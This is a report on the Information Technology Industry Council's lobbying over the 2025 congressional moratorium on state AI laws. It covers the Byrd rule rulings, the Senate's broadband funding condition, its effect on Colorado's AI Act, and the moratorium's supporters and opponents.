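# The Information Technology Industry Council and the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

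## ITI and the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association in Washington that represents technology companies before governments. In 2025 it took part in the congressional debate over the moratorium, a provision of the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May, and the Senate removed it on July 1. ITI wrote to both chambers between those votes. The provision changed several times during those weeks, so an organization's support has to be read against the version current at the time.

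The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with a similar name that commented on the same events, is a separate organization.

### The organization

ITI dates from 1916 and counts Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel among its members, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a ranking of technology associations. In June 2026, a year after the moratorium fight, ITI senior vice president Mike Flynn told the Senate Banking Committee that the association represented 80 companies, including chip designers, cloud providers, application developers and "leading frontier AI labs" (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026). The membership changes, so it may have been different during the fight. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a September story about Anthropic quitting ITI over its campaign against three bills on chip exports, named Google, OpenAI and Nvidia as members.

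A trade association lets competing companies share the cost of lobbying. Members pay dues, and the association's staff follows legislation, meets officials, testifies and signs letters in the association's name, so a company can back a position without signing anything itself. ITI's spokesperson attributed Anthropic's departure to "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" on the chip bills. That departure shows that a consensus position is weak evidence of what any one member thinks.

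Most of ITI's money comes from those dues. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Ltd*, show revenue of $22.2 million in the year to November 2024. Association Insight's *Information Technology Industry Council* reports that $17.3 million of this came from dues. The filings also show pay of $1.34 million for Jason Oxman, ITI's president and chief executive. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* reports that the consulting firm paid ITI $250,000 in its 2024 fiscal year, $43,750 of which it classed as lobbying. If the same share held for every member, ITI would have spent roughly $3 million of its dues on lobbying that year, but this extrapolates from one member's disclosure and gives only a sense of scale for 2025. The Washington firm Fierce Government Relations has also registered to lobby for ITI.

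### Reconciliation, the Byrd rule and preemption

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats in 2025. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead, but according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), such a bill is meant to deal strictly with spending, revenue and the federal debt limit.

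The Byrd rule enforces that restriction by letting any senator object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other policy aim. The presiding officer rules on the objection on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official (Elizabeth MacDonough in 2025), and setting the objection aside takes 60 votes. The rule makes an exception for a provision that is a necessary term or condition of a budgetary one. Much of the moratorium's drafting was an attempt to qualify for that exception.

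Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress usually preempts state laws by enacting its own standard to replace them. The moratorium contained no federal AI rules, and DLA Piper's lawyers called that kind of preemption uncommon. The moratorium's defenders wanted to halt what the industry calls a patchwork of differing state AI laws while Congress worked out a national framework, a single set of federal rules to replace them. Congress had no deadline for producing that framework.

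### The House text

Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published the first version of the ban on Sunday, May 11, 2025. Under it, no state or political subdivision "may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment, as quoted in *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The clause became section 43201(c) of the bill. It would have left state AI laws on the books but barred their enforcement.

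The definitions made the clause broad. An automated decision system was "any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics" or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation in order to "materially influence or replace human decision making". A good deal of ordinary software fits that description. The later Senate text kept the definition. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in a memo on that text, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, that it could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

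A "rule of construction" listed which laws states could still enforce. The Senate's June draft repeated most of the list, and *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), from the Transparency Coalition (TCAI), prints that draft in full. The draft exempted laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline permitting and procurement. It also exempted laws that imposed no substantive requirement on AI (for example, on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax), except for requirements that came from federal law or a law of general application. Fees had to be reasonable, cost-based and equal to those on comparable systems.

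The June draft joins these items with "and". Read strictly, it would have required a law to meet all of them, and an ordinary consumer protection statute would have failed the first because it does nothing to help anyone deploy AI. The drafters probably did not intend that. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium in committee, said that where a consumer protection law did not target AI specifically, "the states will be free to do that."

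House Republicans made two changes to the moratorium before the floor vote, IAPP reported. The ban now covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and a new exemption protected state laws carrying criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material. Democrats tried to remove the moratorium in the Energy and Commerce Committee and again in the Rules Committee, but failed both times. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

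The moratorium was vulnerable under the Byrd rule. Section 43201 also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems, and Obernolte argued that the moratorium was a "necessary term and condition" of that spending. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil replied in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), first published by Lawfare, that this "strains credulity". The department could seemingly replace its software whether or not states regulated AI. Weil also noted that in 2021 the parliamentarian advised against a minimum wage increase as "merely incidental" to the budget, even though official estimates showed large budgetary effects. The moratorium's budgetary effects were far less obvious. Some Republicans also doubted that it satisfied the rule. Senator John Cornyn of Texas said it "sounds to me like a policy change" and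 thought it unlikely to survive, according to a news story carried by MarketBeat.

### The Senate's funding condition

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different text on June 5. It attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending high-speed internet. It added $500 million to BEAD, let states spend the money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband, and withheld money from states that enforced AI laws. A committee aide told reporters that the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to a Roll Call story that ArcaMax carried.

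The change helped because a condition on a grant is part of the spending. The federal government offers money, and the state promises something in return. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, the lawyers Arnold and Bullock (2025) criticized other parts of the text but accepted that a promise not to enforce AI laws is a valid term of a grant. The House version had no such exchange, since the states bound by the ban were not the ones receiving the money.

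Cruz's first draft may not have offered states an exchange of funding for compliance. Subsection (p) barred new BEAD money for any state out of compliance with the moratorium. Subsection (q) contained the moratorium, under which no "eligible entity", the statute's term for a state that can apply for BEAD money, "may enforce" an AI law for ten years. It did not mention accepting funds. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concluded in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State* that the draft was still a nationwide ban, with the funding clauses as a means of enforcing it. That reading is persuasive given the wording of the June 5 draft. The draft as TCAI printed it also lacked the House version's exemption for criminal penalties.

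Cruz's staff revised the text during the parliamentarian's review. They renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it would still last ten years, and set aside $25 million for master services agreements, umbrella contracts under which states could buy AI infrastructure. Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) reported that this money helped the provision survive because parts of the section now had an official cost estimate showing a small budgetary effect. CFO Dive reported that Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, announced on June 21 that the parliamentarian had found no violation of the Byrd rule. The moratorium could now pass with a simple majority.

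### How much money a state would have risked

The ruling did not settle how much money a state could lose. Cruz described the $500 million program as "optional". Cantwell replied that the text put all $42.45 billion at risk, with the new money, 1.2% of the total, used as leverage.

The dispute was over the word "obligate", which in federal budgeting means to legally commit money to a recipient. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, had already obligated the original money to the states. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senate may force states to choose between AI oversight and universal broadband*, supporters of the text therefore argued that a condition on future obligations could apply only to the new $500 million. But the states had not yet obligated the money to the companies that would lay the cable, and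 Cantwell argued in her memo that the condition covered that step too. On that reading, Utah's $317 million allocation, the memo's example, would have stayed frozen until the state certified that it was not enforcing its AI laws, even if it never requested any of the new funding.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, took a position between the two. They read the revised conditions as binding only states that accepted new money, which supported Cruz's position. But the bill also amended BEAD's existing clawback clause, subsection (g), to let the Commerce Department "deobligate", or take back, funds from a state out of compliance. That clause did not distinguish old money from new, so a state that took any part of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could have lost its entire BEAD award. A state that refused the new money faced less risk, but if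 the department took back its old award for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state could get it back only by accepting the moratorium.

This seems the best reading of the revised text because it gives effect to both the limit in the new conditions and the lack of one in the clawback clause. On this reading, "optional" accurately described a state's first decision but was misleading about its consequences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not help Cruz's case by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", since a program that states were free to decline could not have guaranteed one. The Center for American Progress took his remark as a sign that the pause would reach every state.

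### Colorado under each version

Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024, and during the moratorium debate the law was due to take effect in February 2026. It requires companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems are those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The state attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties.

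Under the House text, the Colorado Act could not have been enforced until 2035. It regulates AI by name, so the protection for generally applicable laws would not have covered it. It imposes duties of documentation and care, which the rule of construction did not allow, and its penalties are civil, so the exemption for criminal law, added late, would not have applied. Colorado could have avoided this only by winning a court challenge. The state's general anti-discrimination statutes would probably have remained enforceable. DLA Piper's lawyers noted that it was unclear whether a state could, after the ten years ended, pursue violations committed during them.

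The June 5 Senate draft, read literally, would have had the same result. Under the revised text, Colorado could have declined the new money and enforced the Act, or taken the money and suspended the Act for ten years. The federal government had allocated the state about $826 million in BEAD funds in 2023. If NTIA had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions, Colorado's share would have been just under $10 million. If the state had taken that sum and its attorney general had then sued a company under the Act, the clawback clause would have put the full $826 million at risk. The company might also have raised the moratorium as a defense in court, since Bullock and Arnold thought private parties could probably enforce it.

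Colorado's government was not united behind the Act, though declining looks like the obvious choice on those numbers. A spokesman for Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, told IAPP that Polis supported the moratorium (*Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*).

### The parliamentarian's last ruling

The argument over BEAD reopened the question of whether the provision complied with the Byrd rule. Cruz published another text by June 25. The Senate Commerce Committee said in *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* that the new version made clear that participating states could still enforce "tech-neutral" laws, such as consumer protection laws. MacDonough reviewed the provision again that week and advised Cruz to rewrite it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Center for American Progress.

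Senate Democrats announced the outcome on Friday, June 27. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that the provision could stay in the bill "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million". Cruz welcomed the decision, saying "The issue is settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. But that depended on the text meeting the condition, and Arnold and Bullock wrote that the version circulating on the afternoon of June 30 still had the clawback problem. Senators could also still strike the moratorium on the floor, where four Republicans voting with every Democrat would be enough.

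## What ITI told the House and the Senate, May and June 2025

ITI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws before House Republicans published the moratorium. Early in 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited public suggestions for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a statement of its AI priorities. OSTP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) set a March 15 deadline for comments. In a response quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, ITI wrote that without federal regulation there was "a risk that a tidal wave of state legislative activity could undermine" the administration's goal of avoiding overregulation. ITI wanted the administration to work with Congress on federal rules that would preempt state legislation.

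That was a request for the usual kind of preemption, which sets a federal standard. The moratorium did not set one. In their own comments on the plan, OpenAI called state AI laws overly burdensome and Google called the growing patchwork chaotic, according to TechTarget's *U.S. policy moves reflect big tech issues with state AI laws*.

ITI wrote to the administration again on May 12, the day after the House text appeared, sending its *Response to OMB Request for Information on Deregulation* (2025) to Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget. The office had asked for ideas about deregulation in general, so the date alone does not show that ITI's reply was connected to the moratorium.

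### The letter to the House subcommittee

On May 21, the day before the House passed the budget bill, ITI's president, Jason Oxman, wrote to the leaders of the Energy and Commerce subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade: Gus Bilirakis of Florida, its Republican chair, and Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, its senior Democrat. The subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation that morning. None of the four witnesses came from ITI, but the members put Oxman's letter in the record by unanimous consent.

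It is unclear what Oxman asked them to do. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the official record of the hearing, lists the letter at page 108, but the web edition omits its text. The next document starts on page 109, so the letter was probably a single page. Its inclusion in the record does not show whether it supported the moratorium, because members also submitted material from opponents, including Public Citizen and Consumer Reports. ITI's March comments make it likely that Oxman favored some form of preemption, but they do not establish that he asked the House to pass this one.

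The letter also came too late to affect the subcommittee's work on the moratorium, which the full committee had approved the week before. Bilirakis, one of the letter's two recipients, told the hearing that long-standing consumer protection laws already regulated AI and that Congress should be careful about adding to them. Schakowsky, the other recipient, called the ten-year ban "reckless".

In its next statement on AI policy, on May 29, ITI announced recommendations to OSTP for a federal research plan. *ITI Responds to White House AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI* (Edwards, 2025) describes requests for long-term research funding, standards for communication between AI agents, and investment in advanced computing infrastructure. None of these requests concerned state laws. ITI raised infrastructure again when it wrote to the Senate.

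### The letter to the Senate

Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee published part of ITI's Senate letter on June 27, in the release where Cruz declared the Byrd rule question settled. The committee did not give the letter's date, signatory or addressee. ITI must have written it after June 5, because the letter mentions the $500 million that Cruz first proposed that day, and the words "we urge you" suggest that ITI was writing to senators.

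The text changed several times during those three weeks, so what ITI endorsed depends on when it wrote. The Center for American Progress read the early June draft as a nationwide ban. The later revisions made the moratorium a condition on funding that states could decline.

In the published passage, ITI said that American leadership in AI required infrastructure, and that Congress should make targeted federal investments and provide "a predictable national framework". It gave this as its reason for supporting the Senate program, which it described as $500 million for AI infrastructure. After an ellipsis, ITI wrote that the United States was winning the global AI race but could not take its lead for granted, and it urged the recipients to "prioritize the AI provision in the reconciliation bill".

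None of this mentions a moratorium, preemption or the states, so a senator who knew nothing else about the provision would have thought it was an infrastructure grant.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), another trade group, was much more direct. In a letter of June 24 to the Senate's majority and minority leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, CTA (2025) asked them to "preserve the 10-year moratorium" on enforcing state and local AI laws. CTA named the moratorium in the letter's first sentence and called it essential. It also wanted a national framework, and explained that the moratorium would help produce one by giving Congress "the space" to write it. ITI did not make this connection in its published sentences. The committee's release quoted eleven supporters, and only ITI's quotation does not refer to state regulation or preemption in any form.

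The committee chose the quotations, and it cut ITI's just after the description of the money, where a writer might turn to the conditions attached to it. The release does not show what the committee removed. It could have been an endorsement of the moratorium, a reservation about it or another paragraph on data centers. An endorsement seems the least likely, because the committee was collecting praise for the provision and printed other groups' praise for the moratorium itself, so it would have had little reason to cut ITI's. But this is weak evidence, since staff also shorten quotations to save space.

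Even without the missing words, ITI's support extended beyond the grant. It asked senators to prioritize "the AI provision", and the moratorium was the main point of dispute in that provision. The phrase "predictable national framework" also fits poorly with a pure spending program. The provision included $500 million in federal investment but no federal rules for AI, and only the moratorium would have affected whether rules were uniform across the country. ITI's "that is why" makes most sense if ITI saw the moratorium as a step toward the framework. Cruz's committee could therefore fairly count ITI as a supporter, although the passage it printed does not show ITI asking for a ten-year ban.

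It is unclear why ITI chose such mild wording. Its members may have disagreed about a ten-year ban but agreed on infrastructure and predictability. In a letter on economic security that September, ITI (2025) described itself as "consensus-driven" and said the letter gave its members' collective opinion and "not the position of any one company". The Byrd rule may also have been a reason, since presenting the provision as spending supported Cruz's case that it belonged in a budget bill. ITI openly supported preemption in general. In an undated MLex report, *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*, Oxman urges President Trump and Congress to set a national standard that would preempt state AI laws.

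### Competition with China

Supporters of the moratorium made three main arguments, and the most visible in ITI's Senate letter was international competition. ITI wrote of a "global AI race" without naming a rival, while other supporters named China. "A fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down," Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told the Texas Tribune (2025). They argued that companies spend time and money complying with different state laws, release products later, and lose ground to Chinese competitors that do not have this problem.

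The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a coalition of civil rights groups, argued that the industry no longer needed this protection, telling the Senate on June 12 that AI was "no longer a nascent industry" and that companies were making billions from it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, agreed that innovation was vital to American interests, but told the Texas Tribune that barring the states from acting while the federal government did nothing amounted to deciding on the public's behalf to put innovation above everything else.

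Some politicians accepted that the United States was in an AI race with China and still wanted state rules. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, held up his state as a model at a June 25 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. "If we want AI nightmares, we can leave that to the CCP," Krishnamoorthi said, and described Chinese AI that could trigger a "Uyghur alarm" for police. On this view, the United States is also competing over how governments and companies use AI, and state protections are part of what it offers.

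ITI also complicated its own argument by writing in its letter that the United States was winning at a time when states were already passing AI laws. The argument could still hold, because some of the most demanding laws, including Colorado's, had not yet taken effect, but it rested on a prediction. In the published passage, ITI did not estimate how much state laws would slow American companies.

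The infrastructure money was also too small to matter much in a race with China. ITI's September letter cited a Wall Street Journal story with a headline figure of $400 billion for big technology companies' AI spending. The Senate program came to about an eighth of 1% of that. Any effect of the provision on American competitiveness would have come through the moratorium, which ITI left out of its published sentences.

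### The cost of a patchwork

ITI's "tidal wave" was a version of the patchwork argument, whose supporters usually cited the number of bills as evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations told Senate leaders on June 9 that states and localities had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year. The figure was accurate. *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (2025), published by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, gave a total of 1,079 bills across all 50 states.

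But most bills fail, and a company has to comply only with those that pass. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that just over 100 AI bills became law across 38 states in 2025. That is roughly one in ten of those introduced.

Many of the laws that pass have little effect on the companies that make or use AI. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), an April 2026 report from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, examined 276 enacted state laws and found that only 33, or 12%, had rules specific to developers (the companies that build AI systems) or deployers (those that put them to use). If the share was the same among laws enacted in 2025, that year's 1,000 bills would have produced about a dozen such laws. The counts may use different definitions of an AI law, so this figure is rough, but it is far smaller than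 the number of bills.

Even a few state laws can be expensive to comply with. Colorado's act alone would impose duties on anyone selling a high-risk system there. The Chamber's coalition argued that such laws also affect customers in other states, because companies prefer to sell one product nationally and build it to satisfy the states that regulate, so everyone gets the restricted version. *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the $500 million program, similarly argued that no single state should be able to set the rules for the whole country.

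This is the better argument, but it is a different one. A company that builds one product to the strictest state's standard largely avoids the problem of differing state laws. Its remaining costs come from how strict that standard is, and an equally strict federal law would cost it just as much. True conflict, where obeying one state's law means breaking another's, is a narrower problem, partly because state laws often deal with separate matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorts approaches to private-sector AI by whether they focus on particular uses, particular technologies, or liability and accountability. A chatbot rule in one state and a hiring rule in another add to a company's legal work without contradicting each other.

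Opponents mainly replied that the moratorium covered far more than the laws that caused the problem. In a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, said the moratorium would block dozens of bipartisan laws meant to hold large technology companies accountable. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, warned of a "regulatory vacuum" across several areas of technology policy. The Institute for Family Studies count supports this objection. If about one law in eight has rules specific to developers or deployers, the burden on those companies is a reason to preempt only those laws, but the moratorium was not limited to them.

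Another weakness of the revised Senate text was that states could decline the money and keep their AI laws. Those with the most ambitious laws had the most reason to do so. Colorado would have given up less than $10 million to keep its act. Some states would probably have paused their laws while others did not, leaving the country without the predictable national framework that ITI told senators it wanted.

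### Time for Congress to act

CTA's request for "space" relied on the third argument, that Congress needed time to write national rules before state laws became entrenched. ITI did not make this argument in its published sentences to the Senate, although it called for federal legislation in its March comments. The argument for a pause is that companies may spend heavily to comply with state laws that Congress later replaces, and that states will resist giving up systems they already have in place.

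Critics doubted that Congress would use the time to legislate. Liana Keesing and Isabel Sunderland wrote in Tech Policy Press that Congress had been gridlocked on AI for three years and had passed one significant bill, the Take It Down Act, on intimate images published without consent. They agreed that strong federal legislation would be ideal. TechTarget noted a similar record on data privacy, where technology companies had spent years asking for a federal law to replace the states' laws and the last two major bills had failed.

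Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further at the May 21 hearing. She conceded that a patchwork "is not good for innovation, for business, or consumers", but argued that the moratorium would be "another disincentive for us to act urgently or even in time". While state laws are in force, companies want a federal law enough to accept some obligations in exchange for preemption. A ten-year moratorium would have given them most of what they wanted at the outset, and they could then have opposed any federal bill they disliked. Trahan accused them of doing this to the committee's privacy bill.

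Events since then do not fit either side's argument neatly. States kept legislating after the moratorium failed, and in December 2026 Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reported that their activity was still growing. Their pressure does not seem to have been enough to move Congress, since Sloan (2026), in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, found little agreement in Washington on a legislative response that October. Sloan also noted that states have limited power over a technology that crosses borders, which is a fair argument for national rules but not for a moratorium. If Congress could not agree under pressure from the states, there is little reason to think it would have agreed sooner without it.

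The disagreement was narrower than the speeches suggested. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said there was "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium, published a draft bill along those lines. According to Shaw, it would bar new state AI regulations for three years and require large developers to undergo safety audits twice a year. The draft is closer than the moratorium to what ITI had asked the White House for in March 2025, because it would set federal rules while restricting new state ones.

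## ITI's allies and the opposition

ITI appears to have lobbied for the moratorium in letters it signed alone. In its record of the May 21 hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put "et al." after the names of people who signed for several organizations, but not after Jason Oxman's. Cruz's committee credited the Senate letter only to ITI.

On June 9, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, five other national associations and about 180 state and local business groups sent the Senate's leaders a joint letter supporting the moratorium. The five other national associations represented career colleges, independent oil producers, meat companies, wholesalers and makers of food equipment. Neither ITI nor any other national technology association signed the letter. On June 27, another set of business organizations asked lawmakers to keep the ten-year moratorium for the sake of small firms, in a letter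 that U.S. Black Chambers (2025) published.

ITI had sometimes signed joint letters on other subjects with groups that later opposed the moratorium. ITI and one of those groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, led an earlier letter supporting the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and Amazon also signed the letter.

### Cruz's list of supporters

Cruz's staff gathered these separate efforts into one document. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries in alphabetical order, with ITI at number 21. It has no date, and it does not show which version of the provision each supporter had endorsed. Sorted by type, with a few borderline cases, the entries are:

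| Type | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Technology associations | 8 | ACT The App Association, American Innovators Network, Consumer Technology Association, ITI, NetChoice, Software & Information Industry Association, TechNet, Technology Councils of North America |
| Other business groups | 12 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, "nearly 200" state and local chambers, and associations for manufacturers, retailers, wholesalers, landlords (two), real estate technology, oil producers, meat companies, food equipment makers and career colleges |
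| Companies | 8 | DC BLOX, EdgeTheory, Google, Meta, MMR Group, Pacific Fusion, Southwestern Power Group, Zayo |
| Investors | 2 | Andreessen Horowitz (with its co-founder Marc Andreessen), General Catalyst |
| Conservative and free-market groups | 9 | Abundance Institute, Alliance for the Future, American Enterprise Institute, Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform, Cato Institute, Club for Growth, Digital First Project, Libre Initiative |
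| Trump administration officials | 2 | Howard Lutnick, David Sacks |

The list makes the coalition look larger than it was. The Chamber's letter probably accounts for seven of the 41 entries, since its six national signatories each have an entry and the entry for "nearly 200" chambers presumably covers the rest. The list also leaves out three associations that supported the moratorium in writing: INCOMPAS, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). Two government officials appear on the list of "organizations", so publicly expressing support was probably enough to be included. ITI's entry therefore adds little evidence of its support beyond its Senate letter.

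### What the other associations wanted

CCIA was nearly as restrained as ITI. Its president, Matt Schruers, said on May 13 that CCIA was "encouraged by the proposed moratorium" and wanted a consistent approach to AI regulation (CCIA, 2025). He did not ask Congress for anything specific, but he did mention the moratorium, which ITI avoided doing in its published sentences to the Senate.

INCOMPAS, which represents network, energy and internet companies, emphasized federal spending, as ITI did. In a May 19 letter to Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, INCOMPAS chief executive Pickering (2025) argued that the section satisfied the Byrd rule because the House bill's $500 million for the Commerce Department was nearly 5% of the department's annual budget. Pickering also defended the moratorium itself, as a pause of up to ten years "or until Congress enacts federal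 legislation". The House text had no such provision, so the moratorium would have continued after Congress passed a federal law unless Congress also repealed it.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, supported a pause on state "AI model development laws" and said states could still enforce protections against discrimination. This description understated the provision's scope, because the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, and the House version would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its law against algorithmic discrimination. TechNet later applauded a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

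NetChoice, another technology association, asked the Senate for a "temporary pause" while the federal government developed a national approach. NVCA wanted the federal rules sooner. In a June 26 letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune, NVCA (2025) supported a ten-year moratorium on "all" state and local AI regulation, "paired with thoughtful, adaptive federal standards". ITI had made a similar request to the White House in March, but the bill contained no such standards.

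The Chamber was less committed to federal rules than ITI, which had told senators that it wanted a "predictable national framework". The Chamber's coalition wanted Congress to have time to consider regulations and adopt them "as necessary", so it could have been satisfied if Congress adopted none. The moratorium's supporters agreed on stopping the states, and the moratorium let them put off their disagreement over whether federal rules were needed.

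### Why companies left the lobbying to associations

Companies "largely deferred to trade associations" in the fight, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025), which gave the Chamber and INCOMPAS as examples. Google and Meta, however, are on Cruz's list under their own names, and Fred Humphries, a Microsoft vice president, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, campaigned for the provision on social media.

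Large companies had good reason to stay in the background. Republican critics were calling the moratorium a giveaway to the biggest technology companies, and a letter from one of those companies would have strengthened that criticism. An association could put its smaller members forward instead. In a May 20 letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson, signed by leaders of its council of entrepreneurs, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) said that 80% of its members were small businesses and that only the largest companies could afford to deal with 50 different sets of rules. The argument is reasonable, since a legal department costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. But the moratorium would have freed large companies from the same state laws, and they could let the association argue for it on their behalf.

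Companies also have to work with state governments, which regulate them and buy their products. A company that publicly asked Congress to suspend state laws might have damaged its relationships with many states at once, while a letter from an association spreads the blame among its members.

Axios (2024), reporting on five new members of TechNet, wrote that growing companies want such trade groups for support and "to fight off any bills they don't want". Lobbying through a trade group is also cheap. Adobe reports paying ITI $300,000 a year, and says that most of the associations that disclose their lobbying costs to it spend less than 25% of their dues on lobbying. If ITI also spends less than 25%, less than $75,000 of Adobe's annual payment goes to lobbying on all the issues ITI covers.

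### Whether ITI's members agreed

Anthropic was the most prominent AI company to oppose the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times article in June 2025. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that Amodei understood the motives behind it, including the wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but objected that it would "tie the hands of state legislators" without setting out a national strategy. Amodei also wrote, as quoted by Fortune, that "in 10 years, all bets are off," and he thought ten years was far too long for a technology that could change the world within two.

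Amodei's article is poor evidence of dissent among ITI's members in 2025, because Anthropic may not have been a member yet. Anthropic belonged to ITI by September 2026, when Axios reported that it was leaving, but the story did not say when it had joined. In March 2026 ITI wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, without naming Anthropic, to raise concerns about reports that the Pentagon might label the company a supply-chain risk. Freifeld (2026), in *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned' about declaring Anthropic*, named Nvidia, Amazon and Apple as ITI members but did not describe Anthropic as one. A reporter would probably have mentioned that ITI was defending its own member, so Anthropic may have joined after that letter.

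The other companies' positions are unclear. Of the five that Axios and Freifeld named as members in 2026, Google is on Cruz's list, but OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple are not. OpenAI had complained about state AI laws in March 2025, so its absence hardly suggests that it opposed the moratorium. Companies that left the lobbying to associations would have been absent whether or not they agreed with ITI.

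Some employees of ITI member companies opposed the moratorium. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes workers at Google's parent company, and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice signed a letter against it on June 25.

### The opponents

That letter, published by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025), had about 140 signatories, including labor unions, civil rights groups, musicians' organizations and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. They told the Senate that there was "no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable" and called the broadband condition "budgetary blackmail". Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed, although its president was open to debating narrower preemption.

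Earlier, on May 16, forty attorneys general from both parties had sent Congress a letter opposing the moratorium. (The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts Prohibiting* (2025) gives the number as 39, probably without counting Raoul.) In June, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states followed. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among them. Brandon Guffey, a Republican from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democrat from South Dakota, led the group.

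NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published another opposition letter, dated June 26, on behalf of states, cities and counties. The next day, 17 Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Thune and Johnson to remove the provision from the bill.

Conservative policy groups were divided. The American Enterprise Institute, the Cato Institute and Americans for Prosperity are on Cruz's list, while the Heritage Foundation argued that the moratorium would stop states from protecting their citizens.

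### Republican state officials and the Senate count

Democratic senators were already united against the moratorium, so letters from Democrats and liberal groups could change few votes. Opponents needed four of the Senate's 53 Republicans, because three would have produced a tie and left the provision in the bill.

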